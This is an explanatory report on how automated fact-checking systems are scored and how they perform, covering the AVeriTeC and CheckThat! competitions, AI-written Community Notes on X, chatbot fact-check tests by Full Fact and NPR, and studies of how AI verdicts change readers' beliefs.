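Ev2R, the replacement, has a language model compare facts instead of words. The model splits the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into single facts, and checks each fact in one set against the other set. It must rely on the two texts alone. The results give a precision and a recall:

precision = retrieved facts that the reference supports / all retrieved facts

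recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports / all reference facts

The second component is an entailment model based on DeBERTa, which gives the probability p of the correct label. In the full score, the two components have equal weight:

Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × p

where F1 combines the precision and recall above.

The three answers for Morgan Griffith's claim about emissions can serve as three reference facts: the 2007 total, the 2017 total and the rise in 2018. If a system retrieves both totals, along with the 1990 total and the population size, two of its four facts are in the reference, so precision is 0.50. It has found two of the three reference facts, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Because the evidence doesn't include the rise in 2018, the entailment model might give the label *conflicting evidence* a probability of only 0.10, which would make the Ev2R score about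 0.34.

The entailment model can give credit to retrieved evidence that is sound but differs from the reference evidence. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos give the example of a claim that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. Nigeria is seventh in the reference evidence and sixth in the retrieved evidence, so the facts do not match, but both refute the claim. The researchers did not want to rely on this component alone, because entailment models are prone to the shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues found.

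They also tested the measures by altering evidence in ways that should or should not affect the score. Removing a large part of the evidence lowered METEOR by 31 per cent, and adding meaningless noise lowered it by 32 per cent, so METEOR did not separate serious damage from trivial damage. Ev2R's recall fell by 60 per cent when evidence was removed and by 2 per cent when noise was added. It was less stable when synonyms replaced some of the words, falling by 11 per cent.

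For the 2025 competition, the organisers used only the recall part of Ev2R to avoid penalising systems for useful background that the annotators had left out. They counted evidence as adequate if recall was above 0.5. The aim is sensible, but using recall alone has two drawbacks. Recall gives all facts equal weight, so the evidence in the Griffith example would pass with 0.67 even though it lacks the one fact that changes the verdict. And without the entailment model, the evidence about Nigeria could fail again. On the 2024 ratings, recall had a correlation of 0.31 with whether people reached the same verdict from the retrieved evidence as from the reference. The correlation was 0.49 for the entailment model alone and 0.50 for the full score.

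Even so, the change was a clear improvement. Akhtar and colleagues compared the new measure with 198 human ratings from the 2025 competition and found a correlation of about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. The measure therefore accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in people's coverage ratings, so it is more useful for comparing systems over many claims than for judging the evidence on a single claim.

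### The 2025 competition

The second AVeriTeC competition used 1,000 new claims, all from 2024. The organisers limited teams to language models with openly available weights, because fact-checking organisations have little money and companies can change their closed models at any time. The organisers ran the systems themselves on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, with no outside connections and a limit of one minute per claim on average. Seven systems completed the test, and an eighth failed to run.

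| Team | Seconds per claim | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.7 | 33.17% |
| HUMANE | 29.2 | 27.07% |
| Yellow Flash | 31.7 | 25.27% |
| FZIGOT | 18.5 | 24.40% |
| EFC | 7.0 | 20.47% |
| Checkmate | 22.7 | 20.43% |
| Organisers' baseline | 33.9 | 20.23% |
| OldJoe | 48.6 | 15.17% |

The system from CTU AIC, the team of Ullrich and Drchal, used nearly all the time allowed. EFC matched the baseline in a fifth of the time, partly by predicting the two uncertain labels from the similarity of the retrieved texts, without using a language model.

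The restriction to open models doesn't seem to have lowered the winner's score. When the organisers replaced its language model, Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.90 per cent, and with the smaller GPT-4o mini it was 31.76 per cent. But nobody had adapted the system to those models, and both were already old by 2025 standards.

The teams did badly on numerical claims, which made up 39 per cent of the test. They averaged 0.16 on these and 0.30 on claims about events and properties. The winner scored 0.17 and 0.40. The gap was much smaller in 2024, and Akhtar and colleagues suspect that the new measure is partly responsible. A wrong figure makes a fact wrong but barely changes the word overlap between two sentences.

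No system scored above 0.1 on *not enough evidence* or *conflicting evidence*. The winner's 0.06 on conflicting evidence amounts to one correct claim out of 17. Some teams had stopped predicting these labels, which lowers the overall score only slightly because they apply to just 59 claims in 1,000.

Human raters read the evidence that the systems had retrieved and chose a verdict based on it. When raters found the evidence insufficient, the systems had still answered "refuted" 41 per cent of the time and "supported" 30 per cent of the time. Raters called 79 per cent of the evidence samples mostly or very relevant, but 41 per cent of the samples contained little or none of the reference evidence. These ratings suggest that an editor using such a system would often receive a definite verdict with sources that look relevant but do not settle the claim.

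### How 70 per cent and 33 per cent can both be right

*ClaimCheck* reports accuracies of 72 per cent for InFact and 75 per cent for HerO. These systems came first and second in the 2024 competition, with AVeriTeC scores of 63 and 57 per cent. A year later the winning score was 33 per cent, although language models had improved.

Much of the difference comes from the evidence condition. If a system gives the right verdict for 70 out of 100 claims and its evidence passes the threshold for 47, about 33 claims meet both conditions, assuming the two are independent (0.70 × 0.47 ≈ 0.33). The other 37 correct verdicts count as failures. Some of them are lucky guesses or come from the model's memory, and others rest on good evidence that the annotators did not choose. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it probably understates how often a system has a sound basis for its verdict,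 while accuracy overstates it.

The claims and the rules also differ. The accuracies of 72 and 75 per cent are for 500 claims from 2020, some of which were probably in the models' training data. HerO used a language model with 70 billion parameters. The 2025 baseline has the same basic design, but with 8 billion parameters and tighter limits on search, and it scored 20.23 per cent. On the 2025 claims, a system with 70 per cent accuracy would do slightly worse than one that always answered "refuted".

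Anyone comparing two products therefore needs to know which measure, which year's claims and which evidence collection each company used. A system that scores 33 per cent may still get more than a third of its verdicts right, and an accuracy of 75 per cent does not show how many verdicts have adequate evidence.

### The same systems on other datasets

A competition shows how well a system does on the kind of claim its developers prepared for. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a test of nine methods on four datasets. These were AVeriTeC, SciFact (expert-written claims, checked against biomedical abstracts), ClimateCheck (social media posts about the climate, checked against 394,269 abstracts) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims, checked against Wikipedia). The table gives the accuracy of six set-ups.

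| Method | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, claim only | 55% | 43% | 60% | 40% |
| Longformer, claim only | 58% | 46% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64% | 47% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with retrieved evidence | 71% | 47% | 35% | 44% |
| SANCTUARY, with retrieved evidence | 71% | 70% | 37% | 45% |
| CTU AIC's system, with retrieved evidence | 61% | 57% | 40% | 45% |

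Team Yellow Flash entered SANCTUARY in the 2025 competition. Usmanova and colleagues call it the runner-up, but it came third in the organisers' results, behind HUMANE. SANCTUARY was clearly the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. On ClimateCheck its macro-F1 was 0.31, slightly worse than random guessing.

On ClimateCheck, a classifier that counts the words in a claim and uses no evidence beat both competition systems by about 20 points. Adding retrieved evidence, often an abstract on another subject, lowered accuracy by 19 points for Llama 70B and 24 points for the smaller Llama 8B.

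SANCTUARY and CTU AIC's system were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Usmanova and colleagues trained the word-count classifier and Longformer on ClimateCheck's own claims, so those models could learn which phrases tend to go with which label, while the other two systems had no such training. The result shows that SANCTUARY and CTU AIC's system don't transfer to an unfamiliar kind of claim and that ClimateCheck's labels can partly be guessed from wording, but not that counting words is a good way to check facts.

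The two Llama models gained 14 to 22 points from evidence chosen by human annotators across all four datasets. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but their test with Claude Opus 4.8 complicates this a little. Compared with no evidence, the annotators' evidence raised Opus's accuracy by only 6 points on AVeriTeC and 2 on ClimateCheck, while retrieved evidence lowered it by 43 and 9 points. For a strong model on old claims, the more urgent problem may be recognising and ignoring irrelevant passages. The annotators' evidence is also unusually helpful because they had read the finished fact-check when they gathered it.

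Some of the other figures deserve less weight. Usmanova and colleagues report an AVeriTeC score of 46 per cent for SANCTUARY on ClimateCheck, where its accuracy is 37 per cent. A score that requires both a correct verdict and adequate evidence can't exceed accuracy on the same claims, so they must have calculated it differently or on other claims. They also warn against reading much into gaps of less than five points. They sampled 40 apparent errors and found that 38 per cent involved a wrong or debatable label, but the annotators were two language models whose judgements agreed only moderately.

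### Claims with pictures

In 2026, the FEVER workshop, which hosts the AVeriTeC competitions, turned to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 such claims, with 352 in the test set. The scoring follows the same principle as before, with a recall threshold of 0.3. If the reference evidence includes an image, the retrieved image must also score at least 8 out of 10 for similarity from a model that compares the two.

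HUMANE won with a score of 0.5455, three claims ahead of the second team's 0.5369. The baseline scored 0.1136. These scores are not comparable with the 33 per cent from 2025 because the threshold was lower, there was no limit on hardware, and the top three teams used closed models from Google and OpenAI.

The systems still performed poorly on the uncertain labels. HUMANE correctly labelled none of the 21 "not enough evidence" claims and two of the seven "conflicting evidence" claims. The baseline had the best score on "not enough evidence", 0.19.

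Automatic scoring was also less reliable than it had been for text. On coverage, pairs of human raters correlated at 0.50 with each other, while the automatic measure correlated at 0.31 with the human ratings. The measure was least accurate on the kind of evidence submitted by HUMANE, the winning team, for which the correlation was 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, which human raters often considered sufficient even when the reference evidence also contained the picture.

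### CheckThat! in 2026

The newest CheckThat! results cover single steps of the pipeline. On the task of finding the scientific paper behind a social media post, *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports first place among 37 teams. Each post scores 1 if the system ranks the right paper first, 0.5 if it ranks it second, and so on down to fifth place, and 0 below that. The winning system averaged 0.76, with 0.79 in French, 0.78 in English and 0.72 in German.

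In the new format of the task on numerical claims, each claim came with several chains of reasoning written by a language model, and systems had to rank these chains and then give a verdict. The final score averages macro-F1 with the share of useful chains among the top five. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59.0 for its best English system, close to the previous year's winning score of 59.5. The 2026 system's F1 on conflicting claims was only 12.7.

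The new format is meant to reward good reasoning, but Sinha and Shrestha's system did not require it. In their training data, they counted a chain as useful whenever its verdict was right, regardless of its reasoning. Their best system read only the claim and the verdict at the end of each chain.

Struß and colleagues added a task on writing full fact-checking articles to the competition for the first time. According to *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the best of 11 teams averaged 0.546 across four measures, and the second averaged 0.484. The second team scored 0.996 on coverage, compared with the winner's 0.563, but averaged 0.31 on the other three measures, compared with the winner's 0.54. Ranking the two teams mostly on coverage would have reversed their order.

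### What the tests leave out

AVeriTeC contains only claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, all of them in English. Journalists tend to pick claims that look false, and most of the dataset's claims are refuted, even though Schlichtkrull and colleagues included every supported claim they could find for the period. Ordinary news contains far more true statements, so the same system would make a different mix of mistakes there. The dataset also leaves out claims that no organisation had the time or interest to check, which are the ones for which a newsroom has no existing article to consult.

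Annotators discarded predictions and opinions, and dropped any claim on which the verdicts still differed after the second round. Removing these difficult cases makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves few claims in the tests that reasonable people argue about.

The tests also leave out breaking news. The evidence collections in the AVeriTeC competitions always include the pages that annotators used, so a system never has to check a story that nobody has yet reported on. Even the claims labelled *not enough evidence* come from finished fact-checks. The picture competition includes some more recent claims, but only 22 of its test claims date from after the winner's language model was trained. HUMANE scored 0.73 on those and 0.53 on the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence for recent events is easier to find, which may be true a few weeks after an event but not in its first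 hours.

The AVeriTeC score doesn't measure whether a system's answers are faithful to the pages it cites. In 2024, the organisers tried to test this with a DeBERTa entailment model, which labelled about 80 per cent of the answers neutral. They then read 20 of the answers it had not labelled as entailed from each of the top four teams, and found that between 12 and 20 did follow from the cited page. The model was trained on premises of about 50 words, but the documents often ran to thousands, so the results reflected the model's limits more than the systems' faithfulness.

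The scores also treat all mistakes as equally serious. A system loses credit for one claim whether it calls a true report false or answers "not enough evidence" about a rumour it should have refuted. A system that passes its doubtful cases to a journalist gets no credit for doing so, because the competition counts every claim without a correct verdict as a failure.

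## Use by newsrooms, platforms and chatbot users

In practice, a person often makes the final decision, although competitions score every verdict as if it were final. At fact-checking organisations, software looks for claims and journalists write the verdicts. On X, formerly Twitter, language models draft many of the notes that appear under posts, and volunteers' ratings determine which notes the public sees. When someone asks a chatbot whether a post is true, nobody reviews the answer before it appears.

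### Tools for fact-checkers

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has used machine learning since 2016. The International Fact-Checking Network says Full Fact's system reads headlines, transcribes broadcasts and scans social media for claims worth checking. The claim finder is a BERT model that Full Fact trained on fact-checkers' annotations. According to Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*, it searches hundreds of thousands of sentences for claims and sorts them by type.

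Another tool looks for new versions of claims that Full Fact has already checked. When it found several MPs repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, Full Fact asked them to correct the record. News Machines describes a prototype called Raphael that uses Google's Gemini to find harmful health claims in videos. It located the passages on vaccines in a two-hour podcast, so nobody had to listen to the whole recording. In each case, a journalist decides what to check, weighs the evidence and writes the article.

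Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that the developers ask language models questions such as "Do these two claims mean essentially the same?", because the text itself contains the answer. They never ask whether a claim is true, because they think no model can reliably determine that, and this rules out automated verdicts. The same reasoning would still allow an entailment model to compare a claim with a passage that a journalist has already chosen, since that answer is also in the texts.

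Factiverse's software uses an entailment model to produce verdicts. Other tools help with a single step of fact-checking. One example is the InVID-WeVerify browser plugin, listed in IJNet's *5 AI-powered fact-checking tools for journalists*. It splits a video into frames for reverse image searches and checks for signs of manipulation, but the user draws the conclusion.

Full Fact's developers want consistent, predictable labels because they use them to filter articles. Fact-checkers also need to get back to the source quickly, and Raphael links each claim to the moment in the video where it occurs. Price also matters because fact-checking organisations have little money. The InVID-WeVerify plugin is free, while Full Fact charges other organisations for a licence. Full Fact also offered its tools to American newsrooms before the midterm elections of November 2026.

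Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. An entailment model compares two texts, so it can't tell whether a photograph is real. It could help check a photograph only after someone had found a written account of where the picture came from.

### Community Notes and its AI writers

X relies on its users for corrections. Contributors to its Community Notes programme write short notes about posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives a note "Helpful" status only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. X then displays the note under the post. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be displayed, and most never receive enough.

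*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers on those terms in September 2025. The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. SpaceXAI staff describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

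The process starts when users request a note on a post, or ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. X collects these posts in feeds of different sizes. The largest includes posts that only one person has questioned. A small neural network predicts which posts are likely to receive a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and either draft a note or decline. Several filters discard weak drafts, and the Community Writer submits the rest to the volunteers. The table shows what happened to posts in the largest feed from 2 to 29 June 2026.

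| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Likely enough to earn a displayed note | 116,649 |
| Drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Submitted a note | 8,981 |
| Volunteers rated the note helpful enough to display | 946 |

Some posts received notes after moving to a smaller feed, so the 946 are only part of the Community Writer's output.

Most of the filters predict what raters will like. One of them, ClaimOpinion, is a small model related to RoBERTa. It closely resembles an entailment model, but its training labels come from past ratings of notes. The filter closest to an entailment check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. If a note calls a picture old, for example, the same picture must appear on the cited page. A language model does this comparison using written instructions, and Miller and colleagues mention no separate entailment model.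 After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X displayed, while using 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. By September 2026, X was displaying 86 per cent more notes per day, counting all writers, than before AI writers joined. On 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some may never have seen the post.

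Outside studies disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test of a single AI writer, found the reverse, with 13.1 per cent of the AI notes displayed and 18.0 per cent of the human ones. However, raters judged only 1.1 per cent of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of the human notes. The AI writer tended to submit later, so its notes collected fewer ratings. The human notes in the two studies also can't be very similar, since X displayed one group about twice as often as the other.

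Raters most often faulted AI notes for being unnecessary, a reason given in 51 per cent of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42 per cent of those for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only a joke. The mistake was in choosing a claim to check, so even a perfect comparison with the evidence would not have helped.

The volunteers' control is also incomplete, because contributors can see notes before raters approve them. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that an MSNBC video of that month's "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) also describes raters rejecting AI notes written as if Donald Trump were no longer president. The models had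 probably relied on old training data.

In February 2026, X began testing a feature in which Grok drafts a Community Note when an experienced contributor requests one. Other contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system evaluates whether each new version is a real improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

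### Meta's change of programme

Facebook and Instagram used to add warnings to posts in the United States based on the findings of outside fact-checkers. In 2025, their owner, Meta, ended that programme there and began testing its own Community Notes, in which users instead of professionals decide which notes appear under posts. TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

Meta kept working with fact-checkers elsewhere after the change. In June 2025, the news agency AFP was still checking posts for Facebook in 26 languages, including in Asia, Latin America and the European Union, according to an AFP report carried by Dawn.

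### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask "is this true?" Grok replies publicly, usually within about a minute. No fact-checker or volunteer approves the reply first, and the published studies of Grok do not describe a separate entailment model that compares the reply with its sources.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants on X, between February and September 2025. A later version of the study gives 1,555,275. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two assistants. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, put the share at 17.8 per cent in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages, so the estimate depends on the sample and on what counts as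 a request. They also found that few people usually see the answers.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 47,899 requests, a tenth of those that used phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. They excluded deleted posts and requests about replies, which left 29,294 posts. Where Grok had answered, it rated 40 per cent of the posts true, 38 per cent false and 20 per cent mixed, and declined to give a verdict on 2 per cent.

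This is a very different mix from AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, where most claims are refuted. A system that leans towards *refuted* would score better on AVeriTeC but wrongly reject many accurate posts on X. However, the 40 per cent is only Grok's own estimate. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts, and when it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's *true* verdicts and 80 per cent of its *false* ones. But both assistants search the same web, so they can make the same mistakes.

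Users couldn't easily check most of the answers, and an entailment model would have the same difficulty. Only 30 per cent of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10 per cent offered no evidence.

Grok answers far more of these questions than Community Notes does. Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules bar it from displaying such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Grok may therefore be the only one of the two that can give a useful answer to someone who doubts a true post.

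Renault and colleagues' estimates of Grok's accuracy changed between versions of their study. In the earlier version, which covered 100 posts, Grok's answers on X agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In the newer version, which covered 188 posts, the figures were 57.9 per cent for Grok-3 and 59.3 per cent for the fact-checkers. The gap has almost disappeared, but matching professionals is weak evidence of accuracy when they agree with one another on only about six posts in ten. Grok-3 is also now an old model.

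Wars produce some of the hardest cases for automated fact-checking. One of the failures described in DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) involved an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which drew more than 6.8 million views in June 2025 after Iran's strikes on Israel. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok still missed some manipulated material during the 2026 conflict, but it also gave correct answers that relied on and cited existing work by professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh.

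Requests for Grok fact-checks are useful even when its answers are wrong, because a large number of requests suggests that a post contains misinformation or a newsworthy claim. For this reason, the publication Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests. X uses the requests similarly to choose posts for AI note writers. Grok now replies less reliably than in early 2026, since X limits its replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

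### Full Fact's test of chatbots

In February 2026, Full Fact began questioning chatbots about claims just before it published its articles on them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. The charity put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, then asked again once the article was online. The first round is a good way to measure what a chatbot can do without the fact-check, because many benchmarks fail to exclude fact-checks from the evidence.

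In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Most concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but gave correct answers after the article appeared. Some corrections were less successful. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

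An error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors because Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked. Some of the 39 are mistakes that several models made, so the number of wrong answers was higher than 39.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's use of their developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer apps. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran its trial after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could have found the published articles, so the trial doesn't show how Gemini would have answered beforehand.

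### NPR's test of foreign propaganda

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, got better results from chatbots. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In one question of the second kind, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

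In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the false premise about the monastery.

For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results failed more often than the ordinary links, although they debunked the stories in most cases overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, but Bing's usually did not.

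The standard was generous to both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if its first page had one accurate link, even if few users would click on it. A chatbot could pass with a caveat near the end of a misleading answer. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It warned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. An entailment model could have made the same mistake, because the video's words support the claim.

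Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The summaries are also harder to compare than the chatbots, because Bing displayed one for fewer than half of the questions. But their weakness fits earlier evidence from 2025, when Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information* described false summaries for images from misleading videos about wars, an air crash and small boats.

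NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. An entailment model could help catch unsupported claims by comparing each sentence with the page it cites before the summary appears.

### Why the tests give different results

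Much of the difference between Full Fact's and NPR's results probably comes from timing. Full Fact first asked its questions before its own articles existed. The stories NPR tested had been circulating for between a few days and seven months, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. In Full Fact's own test, errors fell from 33 to six after its articles were published, which supports this explanation. Full Fact's claims also more often depended on identifying a picture, while a chatbot could look up most of NPR's stories as text.

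Web search can make chatbots' answers more or less accurate, depending on what is online. In an August 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of their answers, almost twice the rate of the year before. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise to chatbots that had stopped declining questions and were searching a web full of unreliable pages. NPR's better results a year later do not prove that chatbots improved, because NPR asked only ordinary neutral and leading questions, while the 2025 audit also included prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards (TechBriefly, 2025).

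The grading criteria can change a result even more. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots and reported that 90 per cent of their answers about elections failed. Answers could fail for bias or poor choice of sources as well as for inaccuracy, and only about 36 per cent contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The number of possible verdicts matters too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings for more than 6,000 claims. This is harder than separating true from false, since a model can correctly identify a claim as false and still choose the wrong rating between "False" and "Pants on Fire".

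Full Fact has since started a benchmark that puts the same questions to chatbots every day. For its first report, it asked several chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks. None repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes subtler errors, such as presenting old figures as current and applying rules for one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. A test that checked only whether chatbots repeat known falsehoods would have missed both.

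## How machine verdicts change what readers believe

Field tests measure how often chatbots get claims wrong. To measure how verdicts affect readers, researchers instead show people claims with and without a machine's verdict and ask whether they believe, trust or would share each one. A useful verdict should raise belief in true claims and lower belief in false ones. Some studies therefore report *discernment*, the percentage of true headlines that people believe minus the percentage of false headlines they believe.

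### An early experiment with ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw an assessment by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to see it. The model did far better on false headlines than on true ones.

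| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

On average, the assessments didn't help. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw them than among people who saw only headlines, and 0.3 points lower among those who could choose whether to see the assessments. Neither difference was statistically significant.

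Some of the effects behind the average were harmful. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points and willingness to share it by 9.77. But when it correctly called a true headline true, willingness to share it rose by 11.09 points. The results for uncertain answers on false headlines come from only two headlines, so they may be peculiar to those stories.

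*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 per cent if "unsure" counts as wrong, so readers had little to gain from its verdicts.

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing. These fact-checks were always right, opened with a plain verdict, and commented on the publisher's reputation, so the gains don't show that readers prefer a human source. DeVerna and colleagues added this group in 2024, a year after collecting the rest of the data.

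When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline, they were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had looked at an assessment that correctly called it false than if they hadn't looked. The assessment probably didn't cause this. People may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer. The same problem affects any comparison between X users who ask Grok about a post and those who don't.

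### Stronger models with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with live web search in two experiments with a total of 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot opened with a verdict of *true*, *false* or *unverifiable* and cited its sources. It correctly judged 80 to 91 per cent of true headlines and 85 to 91 per cent of false ones, depending on the experiment and the chatbot version. The table gives the average change in trust.

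| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbot still did more good than harm, because it was usually right. An *unverifiable* verdict lowered trust in false headlines, whereas DeVerna and colleagues found that uncertain answers from ChatGPT raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference. "Unverifiable" sounds like a criticism of the headline, while ChatGPT's uncertain answers often said that something was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it.

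The experiments by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from the repeated rating or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Neither explains why trust moved in opposite directions after opposite verdicts. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had to cite such sites where it could, so the experiments mostly show how people react when a chatbot passes on an existing fact-check. They can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the cited evidence.

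Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

The best evidence on AI-written Community Notes covers how people rate the notes, not whether the notes change what people believe. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* analyses 108,169 ratings of AI and human notes on X, where raters could see which notes came from an AI. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The gap was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often credited the AI notes with neutral language and good sources. But a rater can find a note helpful without changing their mind, and volunteers who rate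 notes are not typical readers.

### Over-reliance on a confident answer

People over-rely on a system when they accept its advice even though it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured this in an experiment that resembled an evidence-based fact-checking system. They gave 80 crowdworkers difficult claims that could be settled using Wikipedia. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten retrieved passages, and some saw a verdict with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time.

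| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims about as accurately overall as people who read the passages, and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests they had not noticed a problem. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

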